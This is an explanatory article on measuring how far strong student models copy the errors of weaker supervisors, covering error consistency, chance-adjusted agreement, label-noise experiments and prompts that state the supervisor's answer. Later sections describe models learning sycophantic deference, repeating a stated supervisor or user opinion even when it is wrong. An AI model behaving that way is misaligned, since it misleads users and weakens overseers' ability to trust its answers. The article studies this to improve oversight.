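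Mislabelled test items distort the measurement most when the supervisor is accurate. Suppose a test has 1,000 two-answer items, the key is wrong on 20 of them, and the supervisor is truly right on 95% of all items. If the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, it will appear wrong on 68 items. On 19 of those (28%), the supervisor is right and the key is wrong.

A capable student will usually give the true answer on those 19 items, and so will appear to repeat a supervisor error. This inflates raw agreement for both the weakly trained student and the one trained on ground truth. Subtracting the second student's agreement from the first's removes most of the inflation, but the mislabelled items still dilute the result. If true excess agreement is 25 points and the two students behave alike on the mislabelled items, the measured figure will be about 18.

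The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If the ground-truth training labels contain the same kind of mistake, the student trained on them may learn to reproduce it. Where the supervisor has avoided the mistake, the weakly trained student may avoid it too, and excess agreement will then count its correct answers as copied errors.

Checking the disputed items by hand helps only if the checkers know more than the supervisor. Doomimir's defender similarly said that human raters may reward a widely believed falsehood or a citation that nobody has time to check. He thought OpenAI's design handled this sensibly because its supervisors were weaker than people and the researchers had better answers to compare them with. When people are the supervisors and the answer key contains their mistakes, a student that copies those mistakes will be marked correct.

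## Correcting agreement for chance

Two accurate models agree often because both are often right. If each gets 90% of items right and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%, so on a two-answer task they agree 82% of the time. At 50% accuracy each, they would agree only half the time. The controls in the previous section account for this by training more students, but researchers often want to compare models that other people trained. In that case, they can calculate how much agreement the two accuracies would produce by chance and measure the agreement beyond that.

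### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this to find out whether image classifiers and people misclassify the same pictures. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between human raters, and called the result error consistency:

error consistency = (observed consistency − expected consistency) / (1 − expected consistency)

Observed consistency is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong, which is a + d in the two-by-two table. Expected consistency is what that share would be if the errors were independent, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for models with accuracies p and q. A score of 0 means the models overlap as much as independent models would, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Negative scores mean less overlap than expected by chance.

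In the LessWrong estimate, for example, the supervisor was right on 60% of items and the student on 66%, and they were both right or both wrong on 82%. Expected consistency is 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34, or 53.2%. The score is (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532), about 0.62.

Two models can score higher than this even if neither learned from the other. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The highest score, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. In one experiment, pairs of people averaged 0.331, while a common classifier scored only 0.068 with people. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems using the same strategy. Similar errors are even weaker evidence that one system learned its errors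 from the other.

### What the size of the score means

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, relate error consistency to copying through a simple model in which one classifier copies the other's response with some fixed probability and otherwise answers independently. Error consistency equals the probability of copying if the two are equally accurate, but must be adjusted if their accuracies differ.

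In the example, the adjusted figure is 0.60. A student that copied the supervisor on a random 60% of items, and was right on 75% of the rest, would have exactly the accuracy and overlap used in the estimate. On a two-answer task, the adjusted figure equals the student's accuracy where the supervisor is right (90%) minus its accuracy where the supervisor is wrong (30%).

The same calculation works for the invented student from the previous section that trained on correct labels and reached 79% accuracy.

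| | Trained on weak labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Student accuracy | 66% | 79% |
| Observed consistency | 82% | 75% |
| Expected consistency | 53.2% | 55.8% |
| Error consistency | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Highest score these accuracies allow | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Implied probability of copying | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The second student has an implied copying probability of 40% even though it never saw the supervisor's labels. Klein and colleagues' model is a way of interpreting the score, and its "copying" can stand for anything that makes two classifiers err together. The 20-point gap between the students is more informative, and it is the same size as the gap in the earlier comparison of how much weak labels raised the error rate on each group of items.

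The table also shows that the correction for accuracy is incomplete. If one model is right more often than the other, they can't be right and wrong on all the same items, so the score can't reach 1. With this supervisor, the student trained on correct labels could have scored at most 0.57, whichever items it got wrong. It reached 76% of its highest possible score, while the other student reached 71%. By that measure it is the more similar of the two to the supervisor, because 18 of its 21 points of error fall on items the supervisor also missed, compared with 28 of 34 for the other student. When accuracies differ this much, a lower score may mean only that one student is better at the task.

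As a partial remedy, Klein and colleagues suggest arranging the test so that the reference classifier, here the supervisor, is right on exactly half of the items. The score then equals the implied probability of copying, whatever the student's accuracy. Researchers could choose this balanced set of test items after training, since a supervisor that is right only half the time on a two-answer task would be useless as a teacher.

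They also recommend reporting a confidence interval, which earlier studies often left out. The usual method is to resample the test items with replacement many times and recalculate the score each time. In their simulations, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items, roughly as wide as the difference between the two students in the table.

### A version that uses probabilities

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. It also depends only on each model's top answer, so two models that give "yes" probabilities of 49% and 51% count as disagreeing, while 51% and 99% count as the same. Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), takes four steps:

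1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, and add up the products over all options. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. For each model, average the probability it gives to the correct option. These averages, P and Q, take the place of the accuracies.
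3. Calculate expected agreement as PQ + (1 − P)(1 − Q) × m, where m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). This assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.
4. Subtract expected agreement from observed agreement, and divide by one minus expected agreement, as before.

Student C from the first section shows how the result changes when a student and its supervisor give different wrong answers. On a four-answer task, the student had 75% accuracy and its supervisor 70%. They were both wrong on 20% of items but gave the same wrong answer on only 12% of all items. Error consistency is about 0.63, while CAPA is about 0.49 if both models put all their probability on their chosen answers.

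Using probabilities can change the score much more. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. Both models choose the first option both times and are right once, so error consistency is 1. But one model gives its answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.6. Observed agreement is then 0.61, expected agreement is about 0.51, and CAPA is only 0.21.

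This sensitivity is a drawback when studying copied errors. If both models became certain of those same answers, CAPA would rise from 0.21 to 1 without either model changing an answer. Even two identical models score 0 if they always give the correct option a probability of 0.6. Weak-to-strong training can change a student's confidence, especially with the confidence loss, so CAPA can change even when the student gets the same items wrong. Error consistency is also worth reporting on two-answer tasks, where it is identical to CAPA computed from hard answers. Goel and colleagues found that the probabilities added little in their weak-to-strong experiment.

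### Does similarity predict what a student gains?

For that experiment, Goel and colleagues paired each of four supervisors with each of three students on 15 language tasks, making 180 training runs. They measured similarity before the student trained on any weak labels, then compared it with the student's gain in accuracy from weak-to-strong training.

Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to the supervisor (correlation −0.85). A student that starts out much worse than its supervisor tends to make different errors and has more to gain, so Goel and colleagues controlled for the initial accuracy gap. The correlation shrank to −0.35 but remained statistically significant (p < 0.01).

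I would treat the smaller figure with caution. Similarity varied little between pairs on the same task, so the 180 runs may carry not much more information than 15 independent observations. A correlation of −0.35 across 15 observations would not be significant. Goel and colleagues also dropped three weaker supervisors after finding that some students became less accurate when trained on their labels. The relation between similarity and gain might look different with those supervisors included.

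The direction has some theoretical support. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows, in a mathematical model, that gains are larger when the teacher and student are less similar, although similarity there refers to their internal features. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful it is to a given student.

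But a large gain is not evidence that the student avoided copying. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, a gain of 7.4 points. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, so students that copied all of their supervisors' answers, right and wrong, would have gained 4.1 points on average. The correlation is some guide to when weak labels help, but much less of a guide to which errors students learn from them.

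### Errors grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues also examined 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's average similarity to the others in its group, leaving out models from the same developer. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test collections, and in all 14 subjects of one of them, MMLU-Pro. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

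Kim and colleagues found a similar trend in matching wrong answers. They also found that, on the leaderboard where most questions have ten options, sharing a base architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more matching errors, and sharing a developer with 6.6 points more.

More recent tests also found that models' errors overlap strongly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical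 for human forecasters.

If this continues, future supervisors and students will share more errors before the student sees any weak labels. High similarity after training would then be even weaker evidence of copying than it is now.

### How much of the similarity is difficulty?

The accuracy-based baseline assumes that every item is equally hard. Suppose instead that half of the items are easy and two models get them all right, while the other half are so hard that each model guesses independently, with a 50% chance of being right. Each model has 75% accuracy, so expected consistency is 62.5%, but observed consistency is 75%. Error consistency is therefore 0.33, even though the models are alike only in that the same items are easy for both.

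In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters in practice by reanalysing Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data. They compared the baselines of both earlier studies with one that includes question difficulty. Their method comes from educational testing, where the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They estimated both from the data, then measured whether models still got the same questions wrong more often than predicted.

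Most of the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had also checked difficulty and found similarity to be only slightly higher on the hardest questions. But they were asking whether difficulty could explain why similarity rises with capability, while Jo and colleagues asked how much similarity would remain at any level of capability once the baseline allowed for difficulty.

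However, "difficult" here means difficult for the models in the sample. If a shared blind spot makes all of them get certain questions wrong, the method classifies those questions as hard, and the results don't show the blind spot. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The models appeared almost unrelated, and their similarity emerged only as models from other developers were added. The same happened with 40 classifiers of one type that predicted people's incomes. The low correlations on the leaderboard could therefore mean that the models are fairly independent, or that nearly all of them are alike.

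Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent errors on items of varying difficulty. A purely statistical correction therefore cannot determine how much similarity is "real". The answer depends on which causes of agreement the researcher sets aside, and there is no obvious right choice for separately trained models.

### Comparing the score before and after training

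Weak-to-strong experiments have an advantage here because researchers can change the labels while keeping the same student, supervisor and test items. If they calculate the score before and after the student trains on weak labels, the student's pretraining data and the difficulty of the questions stay the same, so neither can explain a rise on its own. The student's earlier answers serve as the baseline.

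A rise in the score still doesn't necessarily mean the student is copying. The supervisor has learned the task, so its errors are mostly on hard items. As the student learns, it stops missing easy items, so its errors will be mostly on hard items too. The score could therefore rise even if all the labels were correct, which is why the student trained on ground truth is needed as well.

Suppose the student in the running example scored 0.25 with its supervisor before training. Training on weak labels raises this score to 0.62, while training on correct labels instead raises it to 0.43. About half of the rise under weak labels then comes from learning the task, and the other half still needs explaining. This split is only approximate because the two scores have different limits. As with excess agreement, researchers should also check a student trained on random errors.

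Goel and colleagues' results also give some idea of how much predictions vary by chance between training runs. Their students trained on weak labels repeated 28.1% of the supervisor errors that students trained on ground truth avoided. But the two kinds of student had trained on different halves of the data, and switching halves changed about 11% of a model's predictions even when all the labels were correct. Some of the 28.1% must therefore be chance variation, possibly more than 11 points, since predictions on hard items are probably less stable.

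The corresponding figure was about 44% on the items the students had trained on. The students reproduced many of the wrong labels they had seen but gave the supervisor's wrong answer less often on new items, so measuring this on the training data would have overstated how much of the supervisor's pattern of errors they had learned.

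## Linear classifiers trained on errors they can or cannot simulate

Nobody knows in advance how many of a real supervisor's errors a student could learn to predict, so in an appendix to their 2023 study, Burns and colleagues constructed the errors themselves. They compared the results of training on labels whose errors the student could reproduce exactly with the results of training on labels whose errors no student could predict.

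### The setup

Their supervisors and students were linear probes. A language model turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal features. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on those numbers. On a two-answer task it calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. The x's are the d features of the item, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

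Burns and colleagues took the features from one medium-sized model in the GPT-4 family and the items from SciQ, a collection of science questions. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a probe on 10,000 items with correct labels, but let it use only the first k features. This probe is the supervisor.
2. Have it produce hard labels for the other 13,000 items.
3. Train a second probe, the student, on those labels, and let it use more of the features.
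4. Measure the student's accuracy and its agreement with the supervisor on test items.

The probes were logistic regressions, which choose weights that give the training labels a high probability. They used the default settings of a standard software library, which include a light penalty on large weights.

A student that has more features can match the supervisor exactly by copying its weights and giving every extra feature a weight of zero. All of the supervisor's errors are therefore simulatable, meaning that the student can predict them from the input. But the extra features contain information that the supervisor lacked, so the student might use them to do better.

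### What the students learned

| Errors in the labels | How the labels were made | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Answers of a probe that sees only k features | Little better than the supervisor's |
| Random | Correct labels, flipped at random until they are as inaccurate as the supervisor's | Much better than the labels' |
| Both | Answers of a 300-feature probe, with various shares flipped at random | Close to the 300-feature probe's |

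When the students could simulate the supervisor's errors, their agreement with the supervisor was well above the supervisor's accuracy. As in the main study, that alone is weak evidence of copying. But these students were barely more accurate than the supervisor, so agreement was also above their own accuracy, which means they repeated more than half of the supervisor's errors.

The labels with random errors are the control that the main study lacked. A student trained on them did much better than one trained on the supervisor's labels, so the features were good enough for a student to avoid many of the supervisor's mistakes. Differences in confidence can't explain the result, because both sets are hard labels.

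Burns and colleagues published these results only as graphs, so the numbers here are invented to show how much the comparison can establish. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items. A student trained on its labels reaches 71% and agrees with it on 93%, while a student trained on random errors reaches 85%. By the recovery formula from the first section, the supervisor and its own student are both wrong on 26% of all items, or 87% of the supervisor's errors. The other student is wrong on only 15% of items, so it can share at most half of the supervisor's errors. The two shares therefore differ by at least 37 points, and this difference must come from which items had wrong labels, since the number of wrong labels was the same.

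### Why the students did not copy everything

Even when the classifiers could simulate the errors, agreement stayed below 100%. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data and the light penalty on large weights.

The supervisor's labels follow a straight boundary in the student's feature space, so without the penalty a student could fit all 13,000 of them. But many slightly different boundaries would fit them equally well and would classify some new items near the supervisor's boundary differently. More data would reduce these differences.

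The penalty can also make the student rely partly on a feature the supervisor lacks. Suppose the supervisor gives one feature a weight of 2, and the student also has a second feature that nearly duplicates the first. The student could use weights of 2 and 0, which match the supervisor's, or weights of 1 and 1, which give almost the same scores. The penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training favours sharing the weight. The student may then disagree with the supervisor on items where the two features differ.

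So the ability to simulate a supervisor doesn't by itself determine how much a student copies. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which a very wide network learns from a narrower one. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces its teacher, errors included. If training stops at the right time, the student's error can be far lower than the teacher's. A heavier penalty in the probe experiment might likewise have reduced copying, but too heavy a penalty would also stop the student from learning the task.

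### Why random errors cancel

Suppose the training set has ten kinds of question, with 100 questions of each kind, and all questions of a kind have the same correct answer. The student can recognise the kind but can't tell apart the questions within it. Logistic regression will then give each answer a probability close to its share of the labels for that kind, so the student will choose the most common label.

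This comparison uses three sets of labels. In the first, a random 30% of the labels for each kind of item are wrong. In the second, the supervisor is wrong on every item of three kinds and right on all the others. The third is the second set with 20% of its labels flipped at random.

| Errors in the labels | Label accuracy | Kinds with a correct majority label | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
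| Random | 70% | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Predictable | 70% | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Predictable, plus random flips | 62% | 7 of 10 | 70% |

With random errors, the student gives the right answer a probability of about 0.7 instead of 1, so it is underconfident but still correct. With predictable errors, the wrong answer is the only training label for three kinds of question, so the student learns to give that answer.

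The last row shows the experiment with the 300-feature supervisor. The student is 8 points more accurate than its labels but hasn't corrected any of the supervisor's predictable errors. If the ceiling were 100%, a PGR calculated from the accuracy of the labels would be 21%, all of it from removing noise. A student that outperforms its labels may therefore still have learned every mistake it could predict. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes a similar division in linear regression, where the student filters out the teacher's random error but the teacher's structural shortcomings limit the student's performance.

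The cancellation can be written as a formula. If a share q of the correct labels in a group are "yes", and each label has a probability η of being flipped, then on average

share of "yes" labels after flipping = η + (1 − 2η) × q

When η is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so flipping moves every group towards an even split but never past it. At η = 0.3, a group that was all "yes" becomes 70% "yes", and a group that was all "no" becomes 30% "yes".

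This holds only on average, so the student needs enough similar items. With 30% of labels flipped, the majority label is wrong about 16% of the time in a group of five items and about 2% of the time in a group of 25. Larger groups don't reduce predictable errors, because the majority label is still wrong.

With more than two possible answers, random errors can be even more common without any wrong answer overtaking the correct one, because the errors are spread over several wrong answers. With K answers, the correct one remains the most common as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten answers. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain deep networks approach the best achievable accuracy under any such error rate as the amount of data grows.

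### When the wrong label becomes the most common

The experiment that the LessWrong commenters argued about tested this limit several years before research on weak-to-strong learning began. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained small image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 20 with labels chosen at random from the ten digits. On average, 3 of every 21 labels were right and each wrong digit appeared on 2, so the correct label was still the most common.

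Rolnick and colleagues then made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong one. The collapse to about 50% that Doomimir's defender pointed out came only when the most common wrong digit became as common as the correct one. That is roughly the accuracy one would expect from guessing between two equally common labels. They didn't test a wrong label that was more common than the correct one, but by the same reasoning it should push accuracy towards zero.

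Training adjusts a network in small steps, each based on the average of a batch of examples. Rolnick and colleagues also suggest that the adjustments from randomly wrong labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. Consistent with this, larger batches made a small network more resistant to noise, and when they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy no longer fell as noise increased. The networks also needed more correctly labelled images as noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed 2,000 with 10 random labels per correct one, and 10,000 with 50. This supports the explanation in the LessWrong comments that the networks had too little data to ignore the noise.

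These results are only partly reassuring about weak supervision, because in the MNIST experiments the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. No recognisable group of sevens, such as those with a bar through them, would therefore be nearly all mislabelled. A weak supervisor, by contrast, can be right on 70% of items overall and still be wrong on every item of some recognisable kind. The errors cancel only if the correct label is the most common one in each group that the student can recognise, and a majority over the whole dataset doesn't guarantee that.

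With little data, errors that agree with each other can reduce accuracy more than random errors do, even when they are in the minority. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, finetuned a text classifier on 2,818 examples written and labelled by a language model. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones reduced accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the wrong option that the classifier most easily confused with the right one reduced it by 7.4 points. They point out that in the second case the wrong labels for each correct answer all agree.

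However, they ran each condition only once. They also didn't test a fixed wrong option that was hard to confuse with the right one, so the results don't separate the effect of agreement from that of confusability. They chose the confusable options using the test items, which may have exaggerated the loss. On MNIST, errors concentrated on easily confused digits were, if anything, slightly less harmful than errors concentrated on randomly chosen ones.

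### How far the probe experiment generalizes

The probe experiment used one dataset and the features of one model. Its students were linear, but that alone doesn't explain why they copied so much. Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes on the features of large models, using labels from probes on smaller models. Those students outperformed their supervisors in much the same way as finetuned students did, although finetuning gave better accuracy. The main difference is that a probe on a small model uses features the large model may not have, so its errors may be harder for the student to reproduce.

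Nonlinear students can form new features during training, so an error that is hard to predict at the start may become easier to predict later. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a nonlinear image network taught by a linear one, using artificial data. With plentiful data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but its accuracy could decline if training went on too long. Burns and colleagues tested finetuned language models with several artificial patterns of error.

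The most important limit of the probe experiment is that its errors were extreme by design. A supervisor restricted to some of the student's own features makes only errors that the student can represent, while random flips have no pattern to learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that an idealised linear student trained with squared error inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. A real supervisor's errors will usually be a mixture of the two kinds, and the probe experiment can't show in what proportion.

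## Language models trained on labels with equal error rates but different errors

After the probe experiment, Burns and colleagues finetuned whole language models on labels with different kinds of error. For each dataset, they made five sets of labels by flipping enough correct labels to match a real supervisor's error rate, then compared these sets with the supervisor's own labels. All six sets are equally accurate, so label accuracy can't explain any difference in what the students learned.

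### The six label sets

| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those a small model gets wrong | Errors as they occur in ordinary weak-to-strong training |
| Random | A random selection | Errors with no pattern to learn |
| Longest prompts | Those on the items with the most characters | Errors that follow a simple rule |
| Shortest prompts | Those on the items with the fewest characters | The same rule at the other end of the scale |
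| Least confident | Those on items the ground-truth-trained student is least sure of | Errors on items that are hard for the student |
| Most confidently correct | Those on items the ground-truth-trained student gets right with most confidence | Errors that contradict what the student knows best |

Burns and colleagues wanted examples of pure noise, easy-to-model bias, hard-to-model bias and adversarial bias, but they don't say which set of labels represents which type. Random flips are clearly the noise, and the two length rules are the easy bias. The last set is probably the adversarial one, since it mislabels the items this student would otherwise find clearest. That leaves the set with errors on the items the student is least confident about as the hard bias. To reproduce those errors, a student would have to recognise which items a correctly trained version of itself would be unsure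 about.

Even the length rules take some learning. The labels on long prompts are the reverse of the right answers, so a student has to work out the right answer and then give the opposite if the prompt is long.

### What the students learned, and when

PGR varied greatly between the sets of labels. Burns and colleagues published these results as graphs without a table of values, so the size of the differences is uncertain. They say it is trivial to choose errors from which students generalize well, such as random noise. The benefit of methods such as the confidence loss also depended on the kind of error. PGR measured with one kind of error is therefore a poor guide to PGR with another kind, even at the same error rate.

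They also tracked how often the students agreed with their labels during training on three of the datasets. With a real supervisor's labels, students often generalized well at first and then learned the supervisor's errors, as in the main study. Students learned the longest-prompt errors much faster. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the task from the labels without learning the errors.

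A rising agreement curve can mean opposite things for different label sets. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, a student with accuracy a agrees with such labels on new items at the rate

agreement = (1 − η) × a + η × (1 − a) = η + (1 − 2η) × a

When 30% of labels are wrong at random, a student that is 80% accurate agrees with 62% of them, and a perfect student agrees with 70%. Agreement can't be expected to go higher than that, and any lasting rise means the student is getting better at the task. Under the longest-prompt rule, a perfect student also agrees with 70% of the labels, so a student can exceed 70% only by giving some of the labels' wrong answers. A student that has learned the rule agrees with all the labels but is only 70% accurate.

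The difference in timing suggests that how much a student copies can depend on when training stops, because errors are not simply learnable or unlearnable. The amount of data matters too, since in Oh and colleagues' mathematical model of a nonlinear student, it determines whether fitting the weak labels does harm when data are scarce.

### What else differs between the sets

Label sets with the same error rate can still differ in how many of their wrong answers the student would have given anyway, which is the most important difference for measuring copying.

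Suppose the labels are 70% accurate and the student trained on ground truth is 90% accurate, with all its mistakes among the 30% of items it is least sure of.

| Label set | Wrong labels the ground-truth-trained student already matches | Right answers it would have to give up to copy every error (share of all items) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 27% |
| Least confident | 33% | 20% |
| Most confidently correct | 0% | 30% |

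Each label set needs its own baseline. If a student trained on weak labels agreed with 33% of the wrong labels, shared error would account for all of that agreement in the second row, but in the third row all 33 points would be excess agreement.

Training on wrong labels may also strengthen mistakes that the student already tends to make. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that learn from their own answers to questions about images, warns that two sources of labels with the same error rate can have different effects, because errors concentrated on a model's existing failures reinforce them, while random noise does not. A low PGR on the least confident set could therefore come from this reinforcement as well as from learning a new pattern. If the ground-truth-trained student had seen the correct labels for the items it scored, its confidence would also partly measure what it had memorised.

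Length may also be related to difficulty, but the direction is unclear. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier. It tended to rate longer questions as harder, but they note that longer ones may be easier for small models because they supply more context. The shortest-prompt set helps test for this, because difficulty would be an unlikely explanation if students learned both length rules equally fast.

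The flips can also change the balance between "yes" and "no". Many items ask whether a candidate answer is correct, and if correct candidates tend to be longer than incorrect ones, flipping the labels on the longest prompts turns more "yes" labels into "no" than the reverse. Random flips would leave a balanced dataset balanced. The supervisor's labels are also normally soft on the language tasks, while flipping an answer key produces hard labels.

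Finally, a rule affects PGR only through the test items it applies to. A rule based on length might mislabel 30% of the training items but only 10% of a different test set. A student that had learned the rule perfectly would then be right on 90% of the test and might appear to have ignored the rule. This should matter less when training and test items come from the same dataset than when researchers test students on new kinds of question.

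### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

Burns and colleagues then made the supervisor as easy to imitate as possible. They added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to the end of every prompt, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" when that was the supervisor's prediction. The student only had to repeat that word to reproduce the weak labels, including the wrong ones.

| Average PGR | Original tasks | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
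|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

If the supervisor were 20 points below the ceiling, students would gain about 4 points on the original tasks with plain training and 16 with the confidence loss. With the answer in the prompt, these gains would shrink to 0.04 and 0.9 points.

The average PGR was within a few thousandths of zero, and PGR varied very little. A PGR of zero doesn't by itself prove imitation, but it is hard to see how students could match their supervisors' accuracy so closely across many tasks without repeating the supervisors' answers.

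The confidence loss still produced sizeable gains on several tasks, which fits the large uncertainty around its average effect. It generally failed, probably because it starts slowly. If the student learns to repeat the word in the prompt before the loss begins to protect the student's own answers, those answers will already match the supervisor's, leaving few disagreements to protect.

Some of this deference may have been present before training. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a mathematics problem and tested ways of getting it to identify the correct one, from asking it directly to training probes on its internal features. None of the methods involved finetuning on weak labels. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at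 random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. A model already inclined to accept a stated opinion has less to learn in Burns and colleagues' experiment than the method suggests.

A model can learn to defer to users even when every training label is correct. In an experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every training prompt included a user's correct solution to a problem about greatest common divisors. The trained model tended to agree with users who proposed incorrect solutions. In the training examples, as in Burns and colleagues' prompts, the stated answer always matched the label, so the model could copy the answer without solving the problem.

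As a control, that study also measures how often the model is right when the user proposes no solution. This distinguishes a model that has lost the ability to do the task from one that has the ability but isn't using it. Removing the supervisor's opinion from the prompt would apply the same control to a weakly trained student. If the student's accuracy then rose well above the supervisor's, it would still be able to do the task and would only have been using the shortcut.

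Training can also discourage the shortcut. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses prompts with nearly the same wording, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong. The training target is the model's own response when the prompt omits the user's opinion. This requires the model's original answer to be better than the opinion, which is also the hope behind weak-to-strong learning.

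### What "easy to simulate" means

The supervisor's errors were easy to simulate in the probe experiment because the student had all of the supervisor's features, and in the prompt experiment because the answer was written in the input. For the six label sets, the main evidence that length errors are easy to learn is that students learned them quickly. This doesn't explain the result, because it can't be used to predict which errors a student will copy.

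Canavan and colleagues face the same difficulty. Most methods lost less than 5 points from extra punctuation in one of the two solutions, and less than 2 from a change of tense. They suggest that the professor's opinion does more damage because it is more salient to the model. But they infer salience from the damage, and a model could presumably detect the extra exclamation marks easily too, so being able to detect a feature is evidently not enough to make a model rely on it.

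Researchers could independently measure how learnable the supervisor's errors are by training a separate copy of the student to predict, from the question alone, whether the supervisor will get it wrong, then testing it on new questions. Random errors should be unpredictable and length errors almost perfectly predictable, with a real supervisor's errors somewhere in between. Repeating the test with different amounts of training data would show how quickly each pattern becomes learnable. Before training a student on any weak labels, researchers could then predict how many of the errors it would copy.

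*Trust Functions* shows that a small network can predict many of a weak model's errors. The network was trained to recognise wrong weak labels on questions with known answers, and achieved an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. Most of these results were on benchmarks it had not been trained on, although it did worse when the task format changed. However, its inputs are the weak model's internal features, which the student does not have access to. A test of simulatability would have to use the student's own representation of the question.

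A high AUC would not be enough to predict copying either. For example, a supervisor might get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with 95 of the errors among 300 questions the student can recognise as risky and five among the other 700. A detector that separates the two groups would have an AUC of 0.86. But the supervisor is still right on 68% of the risky questions, so a student that knows the right answers and learns the most common label for each kind of question would copy none of the errors.

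What matters is r, the probability that the supervisor is wrong on questions that look alike to the student. On a two-answer task, an idealised student that predicts the most likely label will give the supervisor's wrong answer only where r is above 50%. Hence:

share of errors copied = (supervisor errors on questions where r is above 50%) / (all supervisor errors)

For the longest-prompt set, r is 1 on long prompts and 0 on the rest, so the predicted share is 100%. For random errors at a rate of 30%, r is 0.3 everywhere, so the predicted share is 0%. Real supervisors' errors could give any value in between. A real student may copy less than predicted if training stops early or if it is slow to learn to reverse its answers.

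This calculation requires correct answers for at least some questions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves, for idealised linear students, that weak predictions on unlabelled data can't determine how useful a supervisor is. In one example, two versions of the truth fit all the unlabelled data equally well. A student trained by the first supervisor has a mean squared error 3 lower than the supervisor's under one version and 1 higher under the other. Benchmarks supply the answers needed to tell such cases apart, but people who supervise work they can't check would have to find a smaller set of questions they can answer reliably and hope that the same errors occur elsewhere.

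Researchers can also measure how often the student makes the supervisor's mistakes before training on its labels. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a speech recognition model that learns from another model's transcripts. Before training on the transcripts, the student produced a given wrong word from them in 10–30% of its attempts.

Whether this predicts copying depends on the training method. With ordinary finetuning, the student reproduced nearly 100% of the wrong words. Kumar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which scores the student's own attempts against the transcripts and so can reward a wrong word only if the student produces it. With this method, the student reproduced 68% of the wrong words in transcripts with one error and 27% in transcripts with eleven or more.

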